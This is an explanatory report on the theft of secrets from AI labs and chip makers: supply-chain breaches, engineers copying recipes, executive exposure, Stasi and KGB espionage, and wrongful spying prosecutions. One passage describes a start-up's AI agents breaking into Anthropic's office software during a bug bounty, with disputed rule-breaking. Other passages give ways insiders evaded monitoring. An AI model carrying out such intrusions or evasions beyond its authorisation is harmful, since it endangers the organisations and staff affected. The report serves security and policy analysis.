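Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the theft also included datasets belonging to Mercor's customers and details of their secret projects. If so, a rival could have learned which skills a lab was trying to teach its next model, and how it asked experts to judge the answers, without breaching the lab itself. Meta stopped working with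 Mercor afterwards, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

Mercor also collected personal and biometric data to verify its experts' identities. CAIS warned that criminals could use stolen internal data to impersonate those experts. Fake job applicants could use the same data. The newsletter also cites a person familiar with the matter who said Mercor paid the ransom, though payment can't guarantee that the thieves deleted their copies.

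### Customer details and office software

Mixpanel analysed how customers used OpenAI's website for developers. In November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset that included the names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser types of some of those customers. According to Apostol's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*, the breach began with phishing by text message, as did the 2022 attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare.

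OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the attacker got no passwords, chats or payment details. The main danger was further phishing, since a fake OpenAI message is more believable if it includes correct details of the customer's account. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected dataset until 25 November, so for more than two weeks OpenAI could not tell customers exactly what had leaked.

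In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, got into Anthropic's office software without having to deceive an employee. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report, says that Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting records, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

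Anthropic said Cathedral had reached only a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and no model weights or code for its AI systems. It also said Cathedral had first spent days unsuccessfully attacking Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours probably exclude that attempt. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

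The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Each has a commercial interest in its own version. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and thought the problem was real. He said that many companies struggle to manage outside software but that Anthropic could have done better.

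The records would have been valuable to a spy even without weights or code. A foreign recruiter could use the pay details to decide whom to approach and what to offer, and the Slack messages might have revealed research that the lab was protecting elsewhere.

In an earlier incident, outsiders apparently gained access to a restricted model, though not to its weights. In April 2026, members of an online group guessed where Anthropic was hosting Claude Mythos Preview and got in with a contractor's login, according to The Slop, a news site that cites Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier and had no evidence that anyone had compromised its own systems. Halborn, a security company, has linked the episode to the Mercor leak, but that connection is much less certain.

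### Controlling packages and suppliers

A short delay before installing new library versions would probably have prevented both infections at OpenAI. Companies can set their software to refuse any new version until it has been public for a few days, for example. The infected Axios versions were available for less than three hours. OpenAI had no such delay on its signing process in March. It then began introducing one across the company, but had not yet reached the two employees whose devices the TanStack malware infected in May. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies have to allow exceptions. It doesn't protect against malicious code that goes undetected for longer than the delay.

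Larsen and colleagues also advise companies to lock each library to an exact version and to run unfamiliar code in an isolated environment where it can't read stored passwords. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends a free tool that scores software projects on their security practices. The tool would help a lab avoid neglected libraries, but it might not have flagged the Axios library, which had active maintainers and was compromised because a convincing stranger deceived one of them.

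Suppliers are harder to control because a lab can't see most of what they do. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers, and Anthropic suggests asking suppliers how they are preparing for attacks that use AI. But a supplier can give good answers and still employ someone who enters a password on a fake page. A lab has more control over what it shares with suppliers. It could send a data supplier the questions without saying which model they are for, require the supplier to delete finished work, and keep research discussions out of any Slack channel that outside software can read.

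## Chip makers: engineers hired away, copied files and an approach to an executive

A company can gain a rival's know-how by hiring its engineers, without planting malware or deceiving anybody. Chip makers have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI labs. Making an advanced memory chip takes hundreds of steps, which different teams work out through years of trial and error, so no single employee knows the whole process well. Ding took chip designs, but manufacturing know-how is more like an AI lab's algorithmic insights, because an engineer can carry some of it out in a notebook or in memory.

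### An old colleague with a phone at TSMC

Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI. TSMC engineer Chen Li-ming left for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), he wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal documents on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone.

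Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, sent him pictures too. He wasn't authorised to use the database that held the material, so between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's account and password. The stolen data included experimental results and details of TSMC's two-nanometre process, its newest manufacturing generation.

TSMC said in August 2025 that its routine monitoring had found unauthorised activity, which press reports described as unusual access to files. Someone has to open a document before it can be photographed, and a company can record the opening. But by August 2025 almost two years had passed since Chen Li-ming's first request, and the records of the borrowed account would have shown the wrong engineer's name.

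Prosecutors used Taiwan's National Security Act, which since 2022 has protected a list of "national core key technologies". Stealing them for a foreign state carries up to 12 years in prison, and stealing them for use abroad carries up to 10. Prosecutors therefore did not need to show a link to a foreign government, which was missing in the espionage case against Ding.

In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, and the others had not appealed. A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*. Prosecutors had also charged the company's Taiwanese subsidiary for not doing enough to prevent the theft.

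These are heavy sentences for secrets that went to one of TSMC's own suppliers. Wu and Ko went to prison for opening documents at a former colleague's request. An AI researcher could easily get a similar request from a friend who has moved to a supplier or a start-up, and might see it as a favour.

Ten days before the Supreme Court's decision, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing technology to transfer it to China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) describes the prosecution as the first of its kind involving China. One of the four, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to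 the Chinese military. TSMC's own monitoring may therefore not have caught the alleged theft.

### Samsung's recipe in a notebook

Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing a process for making a generation of DRAM, the working memory in computers. South Korean prosecutors say the process reached ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016, through Samsung engineers it hired.

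CXMT offered engineers at least double their old salaries after tax and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won, about $2 million, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. One recruit, whom Korean media identify only as Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung and was proud of working there. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, adds that CXMT's recruiter looked for engineers who had had problems at Samsung and for retired experts who had gone into teaching.

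A process recipe lists the machines a factory uses, their order and their settings. According to Jeon, CXMT's first attempt at one was poor. Then an engineer named Park joined from Samsung. Prosecutors allege that in September 2016, before leaving Samsung, Park copied about 600 steps by hand onto 12 notebook pages because he thought the company would notice if he copied files or took photographs. To avoid suspicion, he used a notebook that Samsung had issued. After he arrived, CXMT quickly completed its own recipe of 615 steps.

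If the allegation is true, Park left almost nothing for Samsung's software to find. He could also have carried the twelve pages out in a bag, since guards can't read every employee's notes. Samsung might have noticed an engineer looking through hundreds of process steps shortly before resigning, but only if it compared what he read with what his work required.

The recruits also hid where they were going. Some officially joined a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, and others travelled to CXMT's factory via another city. Prosecutors say this helped a former Samsung manager named Kim get around the non-compete clause in his contract. Under the group's rules, members had to behave as if South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols if they were arrested or banned from leaving the country.

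Investigators discovered the copying by accident in 2022, while looking into a different leak, of technology for chipmaking machines, in which Kim was a suspect. On a server they found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. Park, who was in China, complained to Jeon that he had told Kim not to take pictures. Handwriting analysis later helped prosecutors identify Park as the person who had copied the steps. Samsung had lost the recipe about six years earlier, and investigators might never have found out if nobody had photographed the paper copy.

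Courts have dealt with only some of the defendants:

- Park is in China and wanted by Interpol, so no court has tested the allegation against him.
- Kim first received seven years in prison, DIGITIMES reports, and an appeals court reduced this to six. In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the judges had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. A July headline, in 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, gives a sentence of six years and four months, which may be the result of the new hearing.
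- Jeon received seven years in April 2026. After denying the charges throughout his trial, he apologised to Samsung at his appeal in September and said he was "100%" certain that CXMT's recipe was Samsung's.

Yang reported for Reuters in December 2025 that prosecutors had indicted ten people, five of them in custody. Most of those on trial say they did not know the recipe was stolen. Their lawyers argue that former Samsung engineers built CXMT's process by pooling their experience and memories. Prosecutors respond that CXMT's material matched Samsung's by 98.2 percent. That is hard to explain by memory alone, although two factories with similar machines would have many steps in common. Jeon's confession supports the prosecutors, but he worked on equipment budgets and inferred the recipe's origin partly from CXMT's willingness to order a whole production line at once. He also stood to get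 a lighter sentence by admitting guilt.

CXMT still needed seven years, a lot of money and many experienced people before it mass-produced this kind of memory in 2023. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, but the effect of the notebook is very hard to separate from that of the engineers CXMT hired and the money it spent. Prosecutors say CXMT also obtained technology belonging to SK Hynix, South Korea's other large memory maker, through a supplier. All three companies declined to comment to Reuters.

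### ASML's three leaks

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Former employees of its Californian subsidiary took software to a start-up called XTAL, which they wanted to build into a competitor. In 2018 a jury awarded ASML $223 million, but XTAL went bankrupt. Some newspapers called the affair Chinese espionage, a description ASML publicly rejected.

ASML, which also lost material to a start-up, disclosed in early 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It did not name the person or explain the motive. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML to three years in prison for sending chip companies' files, including ASML's, to a contact in Russia, which is under sanctions.

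### When hiring turns into theft

A company may lawfully offer a rival's engineer more money, and the engineer may bring along their skills and general knowledge. The move becomes theft if the engineer brings confidential files or the new employer asks for secrets that the old one protects. Some engineers leak secrets before a new employer hires them. Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, reports that a former SK Hynix employee gave Chinese companies trade secrets about image sensors while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit.

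What an engineer remembers is harder to classify. Ding claimed that confidentiality rules did not cover it, but American courts can treat a memorised secret as a trade secret. It is hard, though, to prove that somebody used one. An engineer who knows that an approach failed at the old company will steer the new one away from it, perhaps without saying why. A company that hires several members of one team may be able to reconstruct their work even if each contributes only general experience. The CXMT defendants say they did something like this, and that part of their defence is not absurd.

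South Korea and Taiwan restrict hiring as well as theft. In July 2026 a South Korean court barred two former Samsung designers from working for SK Hynix until 30 April 2027 (Wang, 2026, *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers*). South Korea also sets a minimum sentence of three years in prison for illegally taking a "national core technology" abroad. South Korean companies in strategic industries can name key specialists, sign contracts that limit their moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for their travel records. Taiwan has told recruitment firms not to advertise jobs in China, and its investigators raid Chinese companies that hire Taiwanese engineers through front companies.

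These rules probably slow the loss of know-how, but Kim's move to a supposed fertiliser business suggests how an engineer can get around them. Edaily's *삼성 엔지니어 사냥 나선 中…파격지원에 업계 '비상'* (2026) reports that Chinese chip companies are still recruiting foreign engineers aggressively. The rules also hurt honest engineers, who lose bargaining power and may have to sit out a year in a field where knowledge dates quickly. The judge who sentenced Jeon counted it in his favour that Samsung may not have paid staff enough for keeping its secrets. Companies that restrict where people work next could at least pay them while the restriction lasts.

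### xAI and an engineer bound for OpenAI

Most American frontier labs are in California, where contracts that ban employees from joining a competitor are generally void. Researchers often move between labs, and a lab that suspects theft has to rely mainly on trade secret law.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. xAI alleges that before resigning, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files about the company's chatbot, Grok. It also alleges that it found the copying in its security logs after he left, and that he admitted taking files and trying to hide it. In September, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

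Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong, but she allowed xAI to file a new version. She did not decide whether Li had taken anything.

Hiring someone who has allegedly stolen files is therefore not enough to make the new employer liable. But a recruit's old files can still get a lab into trouble, and a few simple steps can avoid that. The lab can tell recruits in writing to bring nothing from their former employer, check that they have not connected old storage devices, and keep them away from closely competing projects for a few months. The last step is similar to what Lin ordered for Li, but a lab can take it without a lawsuit.

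### Do the rules reach executives?

Most of the people who leaked chip secrets were engineers or middle managers.

Nobody has publicly shown that she was a spy or that Huang gave her any secrets. He told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson calling the allegation "groundless". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

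Nvidia's *Our Code* applies to every employee and board member, and chief executive Jensen Huang apologised to staff for breaking a code he had helped to write, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang, Nvidia Code Of Conduct And CEO's Apology Explained* (2026). The company had depended on him to report himself. He told a Senate committee, "I did not volunteer my affairs," and said the board had not asked him directly until recently. He also said officials had never warned him that the woman might have ties to Chinese intelligence, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*.

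A chief executive can hide a relationship with a customer more easily than an ordinary employee, whose manager may notice and ask about it. Only the board oversees the chief executive, and it meets a few times a year and learns much of what it knows from that executive. Executives also meet customers and foreign officials as part of their job, so an approach to one need not look unusual.

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after the first reports. Huang resigned, and the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November (Appel, 2026, *Huang returns to Nvidia after board welcome*). The company also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia originally intended its new chief compliance officer to answer to a board committee, but the officer will report to Huang instead (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly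 to Jensen Huang*). If Huang's conduct came into question again, the officer would have to investigate their own boss.

An AI lab could avoid this by having executives declare their outside interests and any close foreign contacts to someone who answers to the board and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. It could also ask the government to send any warning about an executive to a named board member as well as to the executive.

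## East German and Soviet spying on Western technology: what stolen knowledge was worth

Cold War archives are better evidence of how much stolen secrets helped their recipients than court cases, which mostly concern spies who got caught and seldom establish this. East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. The database survived the collapse of the East German state by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

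### What the Stasi collected

No other East European service was as active or successful as East Germany's at acquiring technology illegally, according to the CIA's *Science and Technology in the German Democratic Republic*. The Stasi's database lists 189,725 items, usually with the date each one arrived, who sent it and a few keywords describing it.

In an earlier version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) counted 2,968 informants, about half of whom supplied four items or fewer. Many were mid-level engineers. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Stasi increasingly recruited West Germans at universities, often before they could have had any secrets to pass on.

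East German companies could order the Western technology they wanted from the Stasi. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi had an office inside the company.

To find out which industries the information could have helped, the economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords, where possible, to 16 industries. An item with the keywords "microelectronics" and "chemistry" counted towards both electronics and chemicals. They could assign about four-fifths of the items to at least one industry, and two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

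### How much it helped

The economists calculated how far each East German industry was behind its West German counterpart in productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They tested whether the gap narrowed more in the three years after a large inflow of stolen information than after a small one. They measured the inflow relative to the industry's output, and allowed for patents, the size of the initial gap, lasting differences between industries and events that affected every industry.

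More information from East German spies was associated with a narrower productivity gap between East and West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War.

Suppose East German industry produced 40 units with the labour and equipment that West German industry used to produce 100. Without spying, it would have produced 13.3 percent less, or about 34.7 units. In this example, spying raised East German productivity by about 15 percent, but East Germany still trailed by 60 units, down from about 65. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) says the gap would have been more than 13 percent larger without spying, which is a different claim from output being 13.3 percent lower. Here the gap would have been only about 9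 percent larger.

The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's own estimate for the late 1980s was a little over 1.5 billion East German marks, which was worth far less. The Stasi may have counted only direct savings, but it had every reason to boast, so its lower estimate is a reason for caution about the higher figure. The spying was cheap relative to either estimate of the gain. The last head of the foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

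Most of the gain came from a few items. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent of graded items as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. Items rated as poor also seemed to help a little, while those in the middle did not.

### Cause or coincidence?

An industry that received more stolen information could have caught up faster for some other reason. For example, the East German government might have assigned both its spies and its best engineers to help the industries it favoured.

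Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by looking at changes in the flow of information that had little to do with the government's current priorities. They predicted each industry's inflow from informants who were already active in 1970, before later priorities could have affected where the Stasi placed them. They also looked at informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired, lost their jobs or come under suspicion. Both methods suggested that spying had a larger effect than the main estimate indicated.

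In a further check, the Stasi's information did not explain changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries that never received it, apart from a weak result for Luxembourg. This makes it less likely that the main result simply reflects trends in West German industry.

These checks are weaker than they appear. With only 16 industries, ordinary statistical tests can make a result look more certain than it is. In the online appendix to their published article, Glitz and Meyersson report a stricter test. The main result passes, but both informant-based estimates fail, because results that strong would turn up by chance about 15 percent of the time. When they used one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the method based on departing informants suggested that spying had widened the gap. With five-year periods, it produced no usable result.

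The main result also depends on how the researchers measure the flow of information. It holds when they divide the number of items by an industry's output, even its 1970 output, but becomes small and statistically insignificant when they divide by the number of workers or use the raw count. The 2017 version of the paper implied an overall effect of about 6 percent, less than half the published figure.

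Spying probably helped East German industry, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Smuggled equipment may explain some of the gain, if the industries that received the most documents also received the most hardware.

### Less research at home

East Germany did less research of its own in the industries that received more stolen information. The economists had no consistent figures for research spending by industry, so they used patent applications as a substitute. After large inflows of information, patent applications fell in East Germany but not in West Germany.

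Some of the apparent benefit of spying came from replacing research that East Germans might otherwise have done themselves. In the 2017 simulation, extra research at home would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost without spying. Relying on theft also made East German companies dependent on informants, whom they lost when the state collapsed.

### East German microelectronics

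East Germany put more effort into stealing electronics than into stealing anything else. By 1970 its experts had obtained and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers to learn how to copy them, and in 1973 a Dresden company was making 80 to 100 computers a year. But in 1977 a report warned the ruling party's Central Committee that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021).

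The leadership responded by spying more and spending billions on research. The Stasi obtained material on the one-megabit chip that Biermann had asked for, and in 1988 the Politburo saw an East German version, which could store about 35 typewritten pages. Western companies were already developing chips with four times the capacity.

*Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) describes Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics salesman who was one of the Stasi's most skilled buyers of forbidden technology. His acquisitions included chip designs from Toshiba. In 1985 he negotiated to buy 50,000 simple memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer at about half what it cost to make them in East Germany. The manufacturer agreed to print an East German company's name on them. A colleague of Ronneberger's let slip that the real purpose was to "save face before the Politburo".

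Zatlin concludes that Ronneberger's successes did not matter, because East German industry couldn't use what he brought home and the gap with the West did not narrow. The productivity study is more favourable, but the two can be partly reconciled, because an industry can gain a lot from theft and still fall further behind if its competitors improve faster. According to the 2017 paper, East German electronics produced about 21 units for every 100 in West Germany in 1972, and about 19 in 1989. In the simulation without spying, the 1989 figure is 15.

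The simulated gain is probably too large, though, because it assumes that stolen information helped electronics as much as it helped the average industry. Electronics was one of East Germany's weaker industries, and the same paper found that information helped most where East Germany was already close to the West German level and had no clear effect where it was furthest behind.

### Why documents were not enough

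East German engineers with a stolen chip design still had to learn how to make the chip thousands of times without a fault. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and have trouble writing it down. An experienced engineer may know which step is ruining a batch of chips without being able to give a rule for finding it. The East Germans had to learn such things for themselves, and couldn't ask the people who had done it before.

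They also needed precise machines, very pure chemicals and a steady supply of spare parts. Western factories could buy these from specialised companies, but the Western embargo stopped East Germany from legally importing much of the equipment. Smuggled machines came without the manufacturer's engineers to repair them. Because every step took time, a copied chip was likely to be out of date when it reached production.

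The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, argued that secrecy was another obstacle because scientific progress depends on openness. The Chinese memory maker CXMT avoided some of these problems by hiring engineers from Samsung, but it still needed seven years.

### The Farewell documents

The Soviet Union ran a similar programme on a larger scale. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X, and some travelled with official delegations. On one visit to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

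Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated this material for the KGB, exposed the programme to France. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that a Frenchman named Prévost had earlier helped him hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials. Vetrov, code-named "Farewell", photographed 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

*The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article by Gus Weiss, is the fullest insider's account. Weiss was on the White House staff and read the documents. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to people the officers had recruited. They also listed what the Soviets had obtained and what they still wanted, and showed that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its targets.

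The United States warned its NATO allies, and Weiss writes that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or compromised. Line X's work in Europe collapsed. By then Vetrov had killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. The Soviets executed him in 1983.

Despite everything Line X had collected, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The Soviets had done better with some complete machines. After the Second World War, they copied a Rolls-Royce jet engine and used the copy in the MiG-15 fighter.

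There is less evidence of what the CIA did with the list of wanted items. Weiss says that in January 1982 he proposed supplying Line X with products that would look genuine but later fail. By his account, altered computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He adds that *Aviation Week* had already reported on the programme. But Weiss had an interest in calling his own idea a "great success", and he offers little evidence of how much damage it did.

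The claim that CIA computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia is the best-known part of the story and the most doubtful. A blog post also called *The Farewell Dossier* (2004) repeats it. Weiss mentions the faulty turbines but no explosion, although it would have been the programme's most spectacular result. He may have had to keep it secret, but his account does not support the claim.

### What carries over to AI

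Stolen model weights avoid most of the problems that East Germany had with chips. Making more copies of a stolen computer took a factory, but a thief can copy weights perfectly at almost no cost and run as many copies as the available computers allow. The supply of advanced chips would be the main limit for anyone who wanted to serve millions of users, but far fewer chips could be enough for a cyberattack.

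Research know-how is closer to what the Stasi collected. The East German pattern fits RAND's view that algorithmic insights are most useful to well-equipped rivals, because using them still requires people who can adapt the method to a different model and deal with training runs that go wrong.

East Germany's experience probably understates how useful stolen AI know-how would be, because engineers can test many AI methods with code and rented computers, without waiting for special machines or purer chemicals. AI models can also write some of the code. In both cases, the number of stolen files is a poor guide to the harm, since a few items accounted for most of East Germany's gain, and one page explaining an AI lab's best idea could matter more than all the documents Ding copied.

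A lab could also lose more than West German companies did. The 2017 paper found no effect on West German productivity, probably because East and West German companies seldom competed. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examined 164 publicly known incidents involving American companies. Revenue and research spending at the victims fell by about 40 percent within five years, but did not fall at companies where the attempt had failed. The comparison is imperfect because companies that stop spies may also be better run in other ways.

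The same study found no sign that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, so a victim's loss is not a good measure of the thief's gain. The export figures are less certain than those for individual companies, and they leave out military uses and sales within China.

If a lab planted faulty material of the kind Weiss described, false know-how would be harder to detect than false weights. A thief can run a stolen model and see within hours whether it works, whereas a mistake in a training method might show up only after weeks of expensive computing. Weiss thought the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had stolen. The lab would have to keep the false version away from its own researchers, who could waste as much time on it as the thief.

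Theft is also a poor way to take the lead, because it yields only what somebody else has already done. East Germany stayed behind partly for this reason, and a lab that stole instead of doing research would probably stay behind too. But a slightly outdated model may be good enough for a thief who wants it for cyberattacks or weapons work.

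## Wrongful accusations, and whether labs should screen staff by nationality

Anyone looking for spies will sometimes suspect innocent people. The best-documented recent example is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from 2018 to 2022. The department won some espionage cases, but it also arrested and prosecuted scientists on charges that later collapsed. AI labs face a related problem in 2026, because politicians are asking them how many Chinese staff they employ and what those staff can access.

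### What the China Initiative did

The initiative was meant to speed up trade secret cases and to deal with "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers at universities and companies who get drawn into passing technology to China. It also covered hacking, foreign investment and covert political influence.

The Department of Justice (2021) listed among the China Initiative's results the conviction of Xu Yanjun, the conviction of the chemist Xiaorong You for economic espionage, and a 19-year sentence for a former CIA officer who had conspired to pass defence secrets to China. Xu was already in custody when the initiative began, so not all of these results can be credited to it.

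The university cases were weaker. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. The most common accusation was that they had left links with Chinese institutions off their federal grant applications. Rowe, in the William & Mary Law Review, found that almost all the accused professors were convicted of some crime, but that prosecutors charged none of them with economic espionage.

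Some of those convictions were serious, such as that of a rheumatologist in Ohio who got 37 months in prison for grant fraud. Others were minor. *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reports that the mathematician Mingqing Xiao got a year's probation for not declaring a Chinese bank account on his tax returns, after a jury had acquitted him of lying about his links to a Chinese university.

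Prosecutors argued that hidden ties were part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even in cases where nobody had stolen anything. An undisclosed job is worth asking about, as Ding's was. But many academics make mistakes on forms, so an omission is weak evidence of spying.

### Anming Hu and Gang Chen

The FBI began investigating Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, because an agent had information that he belonged to China's Thousand Talents Program. Hu denied this in an April 2018 interview. The agent later testified that he had believed Hu, but the FBI continued investigating. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with defrauding NASA by concealing a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology.

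Congress bars NASA from funding collaborations with "China or any Chinese-owned company". Hu did have a contract with the Beijing university, at about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year, and he had answered "no" when his own university asked about outside employment. His own university had some reason to be unhappy with him. But he had also sent a NASA-funded laboratory a letter of collaboration from the Beijing university with his draft proposal, which someone hiding the connection would be unlikely to do. The versions of NASA's rule he was shown did not mention universities, and his own university said in a training document that it did not regard its staff as "entities of China".

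The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all six counts. *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021) notes that the original suspicion of economic espionage had proved unfounded and that the agent had known little about research grants. A NASA investigator testified that the agency "got what they thought they had bargained for".

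By then the university had fired Hu, a Canadian citizen, because he could not renew his permission to work in the United States after his arrest, according to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021). He returned to his laboratory in February 2022, two years after the arrest.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen, with failing to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese bodies. According to the South China Morning Post's *US drops charges against Gang Chen*, the indictment accused his research group of receiving $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. The government dropped the case a year later, by which time Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. Rollins (2022) explained in *Statement from U.S. Attorney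 Rachael S. Rollins* that prosecutors had obtained new information about whether the alleged omissions mattered to the grant review. The Department of Energy gives out its own grants, so it is hard to see why prosecutors could not have settled this before the arrest.

### The physicist with the wrong heater

The arrest of Xiaoxing Xi shows that such mistakes predate the China Initiative. Xi chaired the physics department at Temple University. In May 2015, FBI agents came to his home, held his family at gunpoint and took him away for questioning. They told him only afterwards that he was accused of giving Chinese organisations sensitive information about a superconductor technology called the pocket heater, according to Justia's summary of *Xi v. Haugen* (2023).

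Xi's emails described a different process, which he had invented himself, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Xi then sued. He alleges that the heater's inventor had already told the FBI agent that the emails were unrelated to the heater, and that the agent told prosecutors the opposite. In 2023 an appeals court allowed him to pursue claims that the government had searched and prosecuted him without good cause (Bloomberg Law's *Temple Professor’s Claims Revived Over Wrongful Spying Arrest* (2023)), but it did not decide whether they were true.

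Any specialist in thin films could probably have told the two devices apart in an afternoon. At an AI lab, a copied training script may be a stolen secret or a routine backup, and an investigator who doesn't train models can't tell which. So the lab's security team will need help from engineers, as the FBI did in the GE case.

### How scientists reacted

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, usually because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

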